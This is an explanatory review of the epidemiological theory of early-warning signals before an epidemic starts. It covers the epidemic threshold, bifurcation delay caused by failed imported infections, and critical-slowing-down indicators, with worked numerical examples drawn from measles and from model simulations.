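# Early-warning signals of epidemic onset: bifurcation delay, critical slowing down and model-free detection

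## The epidemic threshold and what counts as an early warning

An infectious disease can cause a large outbreak only when each case infects, on average, more than one other person. Below that threshold, every chain of infection eventually dies out, however often travellers or animals bring the infection back. Above it, a chain can still die out by chance, but it can also grow until it runs short of people to infect. Diseases can drift slowly across the threshold, and researchers on early-warning signals look for traces of that drift in case records before a large outbreak makes it obvious.

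Measles is the most prominent current example. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, report that seven countries on three continents lost their World Health Organization measles elimination status in 2025 and 2026. They link the growing risk to falling vaccine coverage.

### Reproduction numbers

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Kumar and Lo put it at 10 to 20 for measles and 4 to 7 for rubella. Few populations are wholly susceptible to a familiar disease, though, so what matters in practice is the effective reproduction number, R_eff (many papers write R_t): the same average in the population as it is, with some people immune. The 2025 review *Infectious Disease Modeling* gives the simplest link between the two, with the caution that it leaves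 out changes in contact and behaviour:

R_eff = R0 × S/N

where S is the number of susceptible people and N the size of the population.

If measles has an R0 of 15 and 95 per cent of people are immune, the effective reproduction number, R_eff, is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, so 100 cases lead to about 75, then 56, then 42, and the outbreak dies out. If 92 per cent are immune, R_eff is 1.2, and 100 cases lead to 120, then 144. The epidemic threshold is the point where R_eff equals 1. It lies at an immune share of 1 − 1/R0, which is 93.3 per cent for measles. For rubella with an R0 of 5 it is 80 per cent, so the same fall in immunity from 95 to 92 per cent leaves rubella's R_eff well below 1.

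Coverage in the United States has moved through this range. According to *Measles and public health* (2025), the share of children with the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.7 per cent in 2023–24. Applied naively with an R0 of 15, the formula gives an R_eff of 0.72 for the first figure and 1.10 for the second. This does not show that the whole country crossed the threshold. Children's coverage is not the same as the population's immunity, the vaccine does not protect everyone who gets it, and with an R0 of 12 the later R_eff would be only 0.88. Unvaccinated people also live near one another, so a single national R_eff averages over places above and below 1. In 2025, the worst US measles year since elimination, fewer than 1 per cent of counties had 20 or more cases, as Kumar and Lo note.

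### Two models with a trickle of imported infections

Most of the theory rests on two simple models. In the SIS model (susceptible–infectious–susceptible) people who recover can catch the disease again at once, which suits many sexually transmitted infections. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, the first derivation of such signals for epidemics, write it with y for the infectious share of the population:

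dy/dt = βy(1 − y) + η(1 − y) − γy

The first term is transmission inside the population, at rate β. The second is occasional infection from outside, where η is the sparking rate per susceptible person. The third is recovery, at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. R0 is β/γ.

In the SIR model (susceptible–infectious–recovered) people who recover stay immune, which suits measles or whooping cough. The infectious share follows

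dy/dt = βxy + ηx − (γ + μ)y

where x is the susceptible share and μ the rate of births and deaths. The susceptible share has its own slow life in this model: births top it up, and infection, death and vaccination draw it down. R0 is now β/(γ + μ), and long-run vaccination of a share p of newborns lowers the reproduction number to R0(1 − p).

### Why the threshold is a bifurcation, and how imports blur it

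Without imports, the SIS model has two steady states, one with no disease (y = 0) and one with a constant level of it (y = 1 − 1/R0). Near zero the equation reduces to dy/dt ≈ γ(R0 − 1)y, so a small introduction shrinks when R0 is below 1 and grows when R0 is above 1. The endemic state is negative, and therefore meaningless, when R0 is below 1. It reaches zero at R0 = 1 and is positive and stable when R0 is above 1. The two states thus exchange stability at R0 = 1, which is called a transcritical bifurcation.

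The epidemic transition differs from the tipping points that dominate early-warning research in other fields, such as the collapse of an ecosystem, where the system loses its steady state and jumps to a distant one. Drake, Brett and colleagues (2019) stress in *The statistics of epidemic transitions* that the epidemic transition is continuous, so the endemic level is still close to zero just past the threshold (about 1 per cent of people infected in the SIS model at an R0 of 1.01). Outbreaks nonetheless look abrupt, which they attribute to chance. Introductions may keep dying out after the threshold has passed, while the endemic level rises, so cases have further to climb when a chain of transmission finally takes hold.

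With imports, the sharp corner disappears. The SIS equation then has a single steady state, which is positive and stable at every value of R0, so there is no exchange of stability. In a population of 100,000, with infections that last a week and about one imported case a week, the steady state is 10 cases at an R0 of 0.9, 316 at an R0 of 1, and about 9,100 at an R0 of 1.1. Doubling the imports changes these figures to 20, 446 and 9,109. Below the threshold, the number of cases depends mostly on how many infections arrive from outside, so a rising count may reflect more arrivals with no change in transmission. Above the threshold, imports hardly affect the steady level, though they still affect when the first outbreak starts.

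Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, describe the same change as one of scale. Expected infections are proportional to the sparking rate times the population size below the threshold, and to the population size alone above it. They call the blurred transition an imperfect bifurcation. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, define the threshold as the point where R0 = 1 and imports are zero, and argue that it remains a useful reference point when imports are present. That seems right when imports are few.

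The SIS figures overstate the long-run prevalence of an immunising disease. In the SIR model with measles-like values from O'Regan and Drake, only about one person in 900 is infectious at the endemic level without vaccination, because most people are already immune. But a first epidemic, before that immunity has built up, can infect a sizeable share of the population.

### What pushes a disease across

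Researchers largely agree on which slow changes can push a disease towards the epidemic threshold. Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, list growth in the number of susceptible people (as with monkeypox in the decades after smallpox vaccination stopped), adaptation of a pathogen to a new host, and evolution that lets it evade immunity. They also include the "honeymoon" after a vaccination programme begins, when cases stay low for years while susceptible people accumulate. Waning immunity has a similar effect because it makes protected people susceptible again. O'Dea and colleagues add rising birth rates. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, a systematic review of 37 studies, add a climate that becomes more favourable to the pathogen.

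*Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* (2020) simulates a measles-like disease as vaccine uptake falls from 92 to 70 per cent over 15 years. Uptake drops below the threshold, near 90 per cent, in the second year. Where only newborns receive the vaccine, the immunity of the whole population follows much later, because newborns replace only a small fraction of people each year.

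The standard derivations assume that transmission changes much more slowly than a single infection runs its course, so that case numbers can settle around their current level before that level changes. Transmission does change this slowly for many diseases. But a new virus that enters a city with a reproduction number of 3 is already above the epidemic threshold, so there is no approach to the threshold to observe.

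### Three events on one timeline

"Early warning" can refer to three successive moments. The first is when the reproduction number passes 1, which need not have any visible effect. The second is onset, when the first large outbreak starts. The interval between these two is the bifurcation delay. The third is when surveillance detects growth, once enough infected people have fallen ill, seen a doctor and been recorded in the statistics.

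Suppose a disease crosses the threshold in week 0, the first large outbreak starts in week 60, and surveillance picks it up in week 66. Three research teams could each truthfully advertise a four-week warning:

| Event warned of | Week of the alarm | Time left before the outbreak starts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | −4 | 64 weeks |
| First large outbreak starts | 56 | 4 weeks |
| Surveillance notices growth | 62 | None: the outbreak is two weeks old |

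An alarm in week −4 leaves time for a vaccination campaign that keeps the reproduction number below 1. By week 56 the population has been at risk for over a year. Dibble and colleagues warn that returning vaccine coverage to its level just before the outbreak may not be enough, since the threshold may have been crossed long before then. By week 62 an outbreak is already under way and has to be contained.

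Published definitions of lead time differ. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) measures it from the first detection to the bifurcation. *Global region-specific influenza early warning by establishing an epidemic intensity threshold system* (2026) measures it from the alert to the week the influenza epidemic starts. The alert comes when an influenza indicator exceeds an "epidemic threshold", which in that literature means a level of reported activity, not a reproduction number of 1. Delecroix and colleagues found lead times from 10 days to 68 months across their 37 studies, a range that is hard to interpret without knowing which event each team used as the endpoint.

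Studies also define onset differently. Dibble and colleagues counted a simulated outbreak as major only if, among other conditions, at least 15 per cent of the population had recovered from infection and 2.5 per cent were infected at once. They dated its beginning to the last moment with no infections. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, instead used a statistical test for a single jump in the average number of infected people. In their simulations with demographic noise (the randomness of individual infections, births and deaths), the test placed the jump before the threshold in 70 per cent of the series for reported infections, so onset by this definition can precede the threshold. However, R0 in their model rises from about 0.1 to 1 in two weeks, which is less time than a reported case stays infectious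 on average, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when R0 rises slowly.

Whether a warning counts as an error depends on which event it is meant to predict. Olajide and colleagues want a warning of the jump in cases, so they score an indicator that rises before the threshold as a false positive, while Southall and colleagues count the same rise as a success.

### "Model-free" and theory-based methods

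Many of the methods rely on critical slowing down, in which small disturbances fade more and more slowly as a system nears a threshold. These methods track an indicator, a statistic of the case series such as its variance or its autocorrelation (how closely each count resembles the one before). Brett and colleagues, Delecroix and colleagues, and the 2025 West Nile virus study *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* use the term "model-free" for this approach. Southall and colleagues use "model-independent", as does *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues, 2022).

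The label "model-free" is fair in that these methods don't fit a transmission model to the data, but they rely on such models to determine what to measure and which way it should move. For example, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) should rise as a disease approaches elimination, as Southall and colleagues explain, but it stays flat as a disease approaches emergence in the model of Brett and colleagues. Someone with no theory of transmission would not know whether a flat line was reassuring. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, use a more accurate description, "data-driven approaches" that "build upon bifurcation analysis". "Theory-based" is a plainer name for any method that uses transmission theory to decide what to measure, whether or not anyone fits a model.

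One way to anticipate an epidemic is to fit a transmission model to case data. Brett and colleagues fitted a simple model of imports, infections and recoveries to six years of simulated weekly data, once with R0 constant and once with R0 rising linearly, and compared the fits. With R0 rising, they estimated that it would cross the epidemic threshold 10.5 years after the start, close to the true time of 10 years. That is impressive, but they had given the model the true import and recovery rates, which are usually unknown or poorly measured for a new disease.

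Indicators based on critical slowing down rely on theory but don't require fitting a model to data. Classifiers trained on simulated epidemics also rely on theory, because transmission models generate their training examples.

Strictly model-free detectors look for change in the data without assuming how the disease spreads. One example is a surveillance alarm that compares this week's count with the same week in earlier years. Another uses permutation entropy, which measures how evenly the possible up-and-down patterns occur in a time series. These detectors still rely on assumptions, chiefly about what an ordinary year looks like.

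### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of ten case series a score between −1 and 1 based on how steadily its variance has risen. Five series come from places approaching the threshold and score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The other five come from places where nothing is changing and score 0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.3 and −0.6.

With an alarm cut-off of 0.4, the detector raises an alarm for three of the five approaching series (60 per cent sensitivity) and raises none for four of the five stable ones (80 per cent specificity). Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 detects all five approaching series but reduces specificity to 60 per cent. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off over every cut-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal.

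The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen approaching series scores above a randomly chosen stable one. The example has 25 such pairs, and the approaching series scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score tends to be lower for approaching series than for stable ones. O'Regan and Drake built their curves this way from 500 simulations that approached the threshold and 500 that did not.

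If the three alarms at the 0.4 cut-off come 30, 12 and 2 weeks before the threshold, the median lead time is 12 weeks. This median excludes the two missed series. Raising the cut-off removes false alarms but usually delays the true ones.

The AUC also does not depend on how rare the event is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, applying the 0.4 cut-off to 1,000 districts, 10 of which are approaching the threshold, would produce 6 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

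## Bifurcation delay between the threshold and the first large outbreak

A large outbreak rarely starts as soon as the reproduction number passes 1. O'Regan and Drake give two reasons. Infections dwindle while the reproduction number is below 1, so they have to grow back from a very low level. And if the disease has died out, it has to be reintroduced from outside, perhaps many times, before one introduction leads to sustained transmission.

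### Growing back from a low level

Suppose R0 rises steadily, so that R0 = 1 + bt. Here t is the time in years since the threshold (negative before it) and b is the sweep rate, the yearly rise in R0. As long as few people are infected, their number I follows the SIS model's equation near zero:

dI/dt = γ(R0 − 1)I = γbtI

If there are I₁ infections T years before the threshold, the solution is

I(t) = I₁ × exp[γb(t² − T²)/2]

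The number of infections depends on time only through t², so its curve is symmetric around the threshold. Infections fall until t = 0 and return to their starting level at t = T. If infections last two weeks (γ = 26 a year), R0 rises by 0.1 a year and 1,000 people are infected when R0 is 0.8, then only five or six are infected two years later, when R0 reaches the threshold of 1. The number returns to 1,000 after two more years, when R0 is 1.2.

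Erneux and Mandel (1986), in *Imperfect Bifurcation with a Slowly-Varying Control Parameter*, analysed this kind of slow passage with lasers in mind. Their equation has the same form as the SIS model, with a small constant term in place of imports. Without that term, the jump occurs as far past the threshold as the starting point was before it, regardless of the sweep rate. So a slower sweep lengthens the delay in years but does not change R0 at the jump. *Enhanced delay to Bifurcation* (2007) gives a short derivation for the transcritical case.

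Even if the rise isn't linear, infections return to their starting level once the growth accumulated after the threshold makes up for the decline accumulated before it. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) describes an SIR model with a slowly changing total population, in which infections can stay close to zero long after the disease-free state has become unstable, and then rise fast. In *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (2022), transmission depends on people's behaviour, which changes more slowly than the epidemic. Infections also stay near zero for a while after the threshold in this model, which goes through large oscillations.

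However, the symmetric curve soon becomes unrealistic. If the 1,000 infections occur five years before the threshold, when R0 is 0.5, the equation gives less than a hundred-billionth of an infected person at the threshold. In reality, the disease would have died out by then, and only an imported case could bring it back.

Erneux and Mandel found that the constant term shortens the delay. The solution barely departs from the steady state if the term is about as large as the sweep rate (both in the units of their equation), but a long delay remains if it is much smaller. For a town of 100,000 people with two imported infections a year, the term is far smaller than the sweep rate, because the town receives less than one import per million people during a two-week infection, while R0 rises by about 0.004 in the same time. But when imports are that rare, a smooth equation for the average describes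 any one town poorly.

### Imported infections that die out

Dibble and colleagues therefore treat each import, or "spark", as the possible start of an outbreak, and calculate the time until one succeeds. They use R0 throughout, but in a partly immune population R_eff replaces it.

They begin with the chance that a single spark succeeds. Let q be the probability that the chain it starts dies out. If people infect others at a constant rate, for a time that varies exponentially from person to person, then q solves

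q = 1/[1 + R0(1 − q)]

Above the threshold, the smaller root is q = 1/R0, so a spark leads to a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0. This probability is 9 per cent at an R0 of 1.1, 17 per cent at 1.2 and 50 per cent at 2. To allow for other patterns of spread, Dibble and colleagues approximate it as 1 − R0^(−p), where p depends on how unevenly cases infect others and equals 1 in the constant-rate case.

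If sparks arrive at a rate of a per year in the whole population, the rate at which successful ones arrive (the hazard) is

h(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)^(−p)]

It is zero at the threshold and climbs towards a as R0 rises. The probability that no major outbreak has started by time t, the survival function, is the exponential of minus the accumulated hazard:

S(t) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds]

For p = 1 the integral is at − (a/b) ln(1 + bt), which gives

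S(t) = exp(−at) × (1 + bt)^(a/b)

The median delay is the time at which S(t) = 1/2. For p = 1, its formula involves the Lambert W function, but it is easy to find numerically.

With a sweep rate of 0.1 a year and two sparks a year, the median delay is about 2.9 years, by which time R0 is about 1.29. With one spark every five years (a = 0.2), the median delay is about 10.8 years, and R0 has reached 2.08. If every spark after the threshold started an outbreak, the medians would be only four months and three and a half years, so much of the delay is due to sparks that fail to start one.

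The delays also vary widely. With two sparks a year, 80 per cent of first outbreaks start between 1.1 and 5.6 years after the threshold. With one spark every five years, the range is 3.6 to 24 years.

The growth equation misses most of this. With imports added, its expected number of infections reaches 1,000 after 2.1 years at two imports a year, and after 2.5 years at one every five years. The tenfold drop in imports adds about five months by this calculation, but nearly eight years to the median wait. The average is misleading because a few towns with early, fast-growing outbreaks dominate it. At 2.5 years, with one import every five years, about 95 per cent of towns have not yet had the import that starts their outbreak.

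### Sparks, sweep and superspreading

When sparks are frequent compared with the sweep, the median delay is close to √(2 ln 2/(pab)), so quadrupling either the spark rate or the sweep rate halves the delay. When sparks are rare, R0 is usually well above 1 by the time one arrives, and the median delay approaches ln 2/a, which does not depend on the sweep rate. Dibble and colleagues call the first kind of system driver-limited and the second spark-limited.

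A faster sweep shortens the delay but raises R0 at the outbreak, because R0 at the median delay depends only on the ratio a/b (for a given p). If the sweep rate in the example with two sparks a year doubles to 0.2, the median delay falls from 2.9 to 2.1 years and R0 at the median rises from 1.29 to 1.42. In the deterministic model without imports, R0 at the outbreak would stay the same.

Superspreading lengthens the delay. If a few people cause most infections, most people infect nobody, so a chain is more likely to die out early even though the average is unchanged. Dibble and colleagues describe this variation with a negative binomial distribution, whose parameter k is small when superspreading is strong. They set p roughly equal to k when k is below 1, and to 2 when variation is so small that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. Their formula gives these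 medians for a sweep rate of 0.1 a year:

| Variation between cases | p | Median delay, 2 sparks a year | Median delay, 1 spark in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong superspreading | 0.5 | 4.1 years (R0 1.41) | 15.2 years (R0 2.52) |
| Constant-rate infection | 1 | 2.9 years (R0 1.29) | 10.8 years (R0 2.08) |
| Little variation (Poisson) | 2 | 2.0 years (R0 1.20) | 7.9 years (R0 1.79) |

If p = 0.5 stands for k = 0.5, the top row somewhat overstates the delay. At an R0 of 1.2, the approximation gives a 9 per cent chance of an outbreak, but the exact chance is 11 per cent.

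All these times end when the introduced case that starts the outbreak arrives, which is before anyone notices the outbreak. At an R0 of 1.29, if each infection lasts two weeks, the number of cases doubles only about every five weeks, so the outbreak can take months more to become obvious.

### How the formula compares with simulations

Dibble and colleagues checked the formula against stochastic SIR simulations with 7,200 parameter combinations, each run 1,000 times. Populations ranged from 100 to 10,000 people, infections lasted from 5 to 41 days, and sparks occurred from once a century to almost seven times a year. They designed the simulations as a stress test in which population size drifted at random for 100 years before transmission began to rise, and R0 varied with it.

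The formula generally matched the simulations well. It was least accurate with slow sweeps, short infections, frequent sparks and small populations, where outbreaks tended to come later than predicted. At the lowest sparking rate, a 1 per cent faster sweep shortened the median delay by about 0.3 per cent in both the formula and the simulations. At the highest rate, it shortened the simulated median by 0.8 per cent, twice as much as the formula predicted.

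Dibble and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their strict definition of a major outbreak, which requires 2.5 per cent of the population to be infected at the same time. By a standard SIR calculation, an outbreak in a large, fully susceptible population with a constant R0 reaches that level only if R0 is about 1.27 or more. In the example with two sparks a year, the formula predicts that almost half of all first outbreaks start before R0 reaches that value. Many of those would be too small to count in the simulations, so the measured delay would continue until a larger one occurred. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to define a large outbreak, and less about how chains of infection behave. The formula also ignores the fact that small early outbreaks reduce the number of susceptible people.

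The formula also assumes that R0 rises linearly. If R0 instead jumps to a new value and stays there, the hazard is constant. With p = 1, two sparks a year and a jump to R0 = 1.2, the median delay is about 2.1 years.

### The delays in O'Regan and Drake's runs

O'Regan and Drake simulated the approach to emergence in both standard models and saw delays in each, but the causes differ.

The SIS runs follow a disease with infections that last ten years, in a population of 50,000 with one imported infection a year. R0 starts at 0.4, rises by 0.02 a year and passes 1 in year 30. Slow growth then delays the outbreak. Imports don't limit it, because each imported infection lasts so long that some are nearly always present. By year 70, R0 is 1.8 and the steady state would be about 22,000 infected people, but the growth equation with imports gives fewer than 300. The plotted run stays similarly low.

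The SIR simulations use infections lasting 22 days, a population of 100,000 and about 14 imported cases a year. The vaccinated share of newborns falls steadily from 96 per cent, and O'Regan and Drake place the threshold at about year 10, when coverage drops below the critical level. Outbreaks stay small and sporadic for at least ten more years. The deterministic solution doesn't reach the endemic level until around year 55.

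Most of that isn't bifurcation delay in the sense of time spent with a reproduction number above 1. O'Regan and Drake date the threshold by the vaccination of newborns, and the immunity of the whole population lags far behind. With births replacing 2 per cent of the population a year, their equation for the susceptible share gives an R_eff of only about 0.71 in year 10, even if infection removes no one from that share. R_eff reaches 1 no earlier than about year 34. One would therefore expect the decade after the nominal threshold to be quiet, because the disease still cannot spread. This also matters for judging alarms, since O'Regan and Drake tested their indicators only on the years up to the nominal threshold.

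The same problem would arise with real vaccination records. The waiting time in the formula starts when the immunity of the whole population falls below the critical level. A forecaster who counts from the date when infant coverage falls below that level could start decades too early.

### Small clusters, larger outbreaks and lost vaccination

A run of small clusters doesn't prove that R0 is below 1. In the example with two sparks a year, 47 per cent of towns have had no successful spark three years after the threshold, although each has had about six imported infections.

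Cluster sizes are also little help in telling whether R0 has passed the threshold. For p = 1, chains that die out at a constant R0 of 1.25 have exactly the same size distribution as chains at an R0 of 0.8. (In general, failed chains at R0 look like chains at 1/R0.) The only difference is that one chain in five at 1.25 doesn't die out, and the two situations look alike until such a chain occurs. Dibble and colleagues call telling them apart a major difficulty for risk assessment.

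Longer delays also lead to larger outbreaks, because R0 keeps rising during the delay. In the standard SIR model, an outbreak at an R0 of 1.29 infects about 41 per cent of the susceptible people, and one at 2.08 infects about 82 per cent. In simulations by Dibble and colleagues, runs with the same parameters also had larger outbreaks when the delay was longer.

This pattern doesn't hold across different diseases. For the same increase in the transmission rate, R0 rises faster for a disease with a longer infectious period, so its outbreaks can be both earlier and larger. When falling immunity drives the rise in R_eff, the sweep rate is R0 times the yearly fall in the immune share of the population. A fall of one percentage point a year raises R_eff by 0.15 a year for measles with an R0 of 15, and by 0.05 a year for rubella with an R0 of 5.

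The length of the delay also determines how much lost immunity a vaccination campaign has to restore. For measles with an R0 of 15, a sweep rate of 0.1 a year means that immunity falls by two thirds of a percentage point each year. If the outbreak comes after the median delay of 2.9 years, immunity has fallen from 93.3 per cent at the threshold to 91.4 per cent. Restoring it to its level a year before the outbreak would raise it only to 92.1 per cent, at which R_eff is still about 1.19.

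The delay can also lead investigators to blame the wrong cause. In the University of Georgia's *Study explains factors that influence the timing of infectious disease outbreaks*, an announcement of the 2016 work, Christopher Dibble gives the example of an epidemic in March. The change that made it possible may have come well before January or February, when investigators would be tempted to look for a cause. Delay can also hide the success of a vaccination campaign. O'Regan and Drake point out that cases may linger after vaccination has pushed a disease below the threshold, and that stopping the campaign then could let the disease return.

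### From slowing down to a waiting-time forecast

Dibble and colleagues propose estimating the sweep rate, b, from critical slowing down. Drake and colleagues show that, in the SIR model with few imports, a small disturbance in case numbers below the threshold fades at a rate of about (γ + μ)(1 − R_eff). Measuring this rate therefore gives an estimate of R_eff, and so of the distance to the threshold, which O'Dea and colleagues have worked on estimating. Repeated estimates of this distance give b.

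Suppose infections last two weeks and disturbances fade at a rate of 5.2 a year, so R_eff is 0.8. A year later the rate is 2.6, so R_eff is 0.9. The sweep rate is then 0.1 a year, and the threshold is one year away if the trend continues. If health officials also know that about two infections a year arrive from outside, the formula for p = 1 gives a 10 per cent chance that a major outbreak starts within 2.1 years of the second measurement, 50 per cent within 3.9 years and 90 per cent within 6.6 years.

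An error in the sweep rate b changes both the predicted time to the threshold and the predicted delay after it. If the true rate is 0.05, the threshold is two years away instead of one, and the median delay is 4.0 years instead of 2.9, so the median forecast moves from 3.9 to 6 years. If officials detect only half of the imports, they will expect the outbreak too late.

Nobody appears to have forecast a real outbreak this way. In the 2016 announcement, Dibble said the team hoped to build a system that would predict both the threshold and the range of likely delays. Three years later, Drake and colleagues described their forecasting tools as still in development. Dibble and colleagues also suggested using the formula to estimate when a past epidemic crossed the threshold, but nobody seems to have published an example.

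The closest real-world calculations come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* combined estimates of how many infected travellers would reach a country with the probability that each chain of transmission would die out, to estimate the chance of a major outbreak there. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimated how long the drop in travel from China in early 2020 delayed a major epidemic elsewhere. Exported cases fell by about 70 per cent, but the median delay for Japan was two days, and less than one day in some scenarios.

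Both studies had to account for sparks that fail, but neither involved a slow approach to the threshold. The risk assessment used a baseline R0 of 2.6, at which most sparks succeed in the p = 1 model. The two days are the difference between an epidemic with travel restrictions and one without, not the time since R0 passed 1.

Re-emerging measles fits the theory better, since immunity declines gradually and infections keep arriving from abroad. Kumar and Lo wrote in 2026 that whether an imported case sets off a sustained outbreak is a matter of chance, and that the field still needs well-validated models of where the risk is highest. A single outbreak could hardly validate a waiting-time forecast, because almost any outcome would fit a prediction of one to six years. A fair test would need forecasts for many districts, made in advance, and a check of whether about half of the outbreaks had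 started by the predicted medians.

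## Critical slowing down before the threshold

Suppose a traveller brings one extra infection into a population where R0 is below 1. The traveller infects others at rate β and recovers at rate γ, and so does everyone further down the chain. Each infected person therefore adds to the chain at rate β and leaves it at rate γ, and the expected number of infected people after time t is

exp[−γ(1 − R0)t]

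If infections last a week on average, this number falls to 37 per cent (1/e) of its starting value after two weeks at an R0 of 0.5, after ten weeks at 0.9 and after 100 weeks at 0.99. Nobody is ill for longer. The chain lasts because its members come closer to replacing themselves. This is critical slowing down, and the time 1/[γ(1 − R0)] is the decay time. (In a partly immune population, R_eff again takes the place of R0.)

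Most chains are still short. At an R0 of 0.9, 53 per cent end with the first case. Only about one chain in 18 is still going after ten weeks, but those that are contain nearly seven infected people on average. At an R0 of 0.5, one chain in 300 lasts that long. In their 2017 paper, Brett and colleagues explain that slowing down occurs because, as R0 rises, an import is more likely to start a large chain that takes a long time to die out.

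### Deriving the indicators

The 2017 paper takes its indicators from the birth–death–immigration process, one of the simplest models of a disease below the threshold. A birth is an infection, a death is a recovery and an immigrant is an imported case. The model does not account for infections using up susceptible people, which is reasonable when few people are infected.

Let a be the rate at which imported cases arrive in the whole population. The mean number of infected people, m, follows

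dm/dt = a − γ(1 − R0)m

and settles at

m = (a/γ)/(1 − R0)

For the variance, V, consider what pushes the count around. Every infection, import or recovery moves it by one, and these events add to the variance at the rate at which they happen. In the steady state arrivals balance recoveries, so that rate is 2γm. Meanwhile the fading of old disturbances removes variance at rate 2γ(1 − R0)V. Setting the two equal gives

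V = m/(1 − R0) = (a/γ)/(1 − R0)²

The index of dispersion, the variance divided by the mean, is therefore 1/(1 − R0). The coefficient of variation, √V/m = 1/√(a/γ), does not depend on R0, because the standard deviation and the mean grow in proportion. If more people than usual are infected today, the expected surplus shrinks by the factor exp[−γ(1 − R0)τ] over a lag τ, and this factor is the autocorrelation at that lag.

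The following values are for infections that last a week and four imported cases a week:

| R0 | Mean infected | Variance | Index of dispersion | Coefficient of variation | Autocorrelation, one-week lag | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 weeks |
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 5 weeks |
| 0.9 | 40 | 400 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 10 weeks |
| 0.95 | 80 | 1,600 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 20 weeks |

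The index of dispersion rises much faster near the threshold. It increases by 1 as R0 goes from 0 to 0.5, and by 10 as R0 goes from 0.9 to 0.95. The autocorrelation climbs more evenly, but at a one-week lag it starts at 0.37 even without transmission, because some people infected this week are still infected next week. Its usefulness also depends on the lag. As R0 goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.67 at a four-week lag, but only from 0.93 to 0.99 at a one-day lag.

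*Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for several more indicators from the same model. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of counts is, equals (1 + R0)/√(a/γ). In the example it rises from 0.75 to 0.95 as R0 goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a small change for a statistic that a few extreme weeks can dominate. The step-to-step change in the variance grows as 1/(1 − R0)³, so it rises more steeply than the variance itself.

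The 2017 paper also considers two measures from information theory. Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the counts are, should rise, because large outbreaks become less rare. Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces the series, should fall as successive counts come to resemble each other.

### Why not just watch the mean?

The mean is also proportional to 1/(1 − R0) and is easier to estimate than a variance or an autocorrelation. O'Dea and Drake (2018) raise this objection to their own field in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* and call the mean the natural choice in such simple models.

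The mean is ambiguous because it also rises with imports. If imports double from four to eight a week, the mean and the variance both double, but the index of dispersion, the autocorrelation and the decay time don't change. An official who sees twice as many cases with the same autocorrelation therefore has some reason to suspect more imports. If both rise, there is reason to suspect more transmission. O'Dea and Drake similarly argue that if doctors begin to report a larger share of cases, the mean rises but the decay time doesn't.

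### Small populations and fast change

The formulas assume an unlimited supply of susceptible people. Brett and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating the SIS model and the SIRS model, in which immunity wears off, with R0 fixed at a series of values and 4,000 weeks of data at each. Below the threshold, the indicators matched the formulas in large populations, but most rose less in small ones because each infection leaves fewer susceptible people to sustain a long chain of transmission. In a rough calculation with one import a week and an R0 of 0.9, the birth–death–immigration formula gives a mean of 10 infected people, while the SIS equation gives 9.9 in a population of 10,000 and 6.1 in a population of 100.

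Lasting immunity makes this worse because people who recover cannot be reinfected for years. Brett and colleagues found that some indicators in a population of a million with long-lasting immunity behaved much as they did in a population of 10,000 without immunity. With 100 people and immunity lasting 5 or 25 years, the indicators hardly changed with R0. Above the threshold, the coefficient of variation falls in the SIS model but can rise, fall or stay flat in the SIRS model.

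Slowing down also undermines the assumption that R0 changes slowly enough for the count to settle. As R0 nears 1, the decay time 1/[γ(1 − R0)] grows while the time left before the threshold, (1 − R0)/b for a sweep rate b, shrinks. The two are equal when

1 − R0 = √(b/γ)

For a one-week infection and a sweep rate of 0.1 a year, that happens at an R0 of about 0.96, so the formulas are reasonably accurate for most of the approach to the threshold. In O'Regan and Drake's SIS runs, where infections last ten years, it happens at about 0.55, soon after the start, so the count lags behind R0 for most of the approach. This probably partly explains why indicators of emergence did little better than chance in that test.

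### The general result for fluctuations

O'Regan and Drake had derived their indicators four years before Brett and colleagues, by a method that also covers diseases above the threshold. They split the number of infected people, I, into a smooth part and a random part:

I = Nφ + √N z

Here N is the population size, φ is the infectious share according to the deterministic equation, and z is the random deviation. The method, called the van Kampen system-size expansion, inserts this split into the equations for the probabilities of every possible count and sorts the terms by powers of N. The largest terms give back the deterministic model. The next largest give a linear equation for the deviations:

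dz = λz dt + √Q dW

where dW is random noise. The eigenvalue λ is negative, and its size is the rate at which deviations fade. Q is the strength of the noise, which equals the rate of infections and recoveries per head of population. For the SIS model the variance of z and its autocorrelation are

variance = Q/(2|λ|)

autocorrelation = exp(−|λ|τ)

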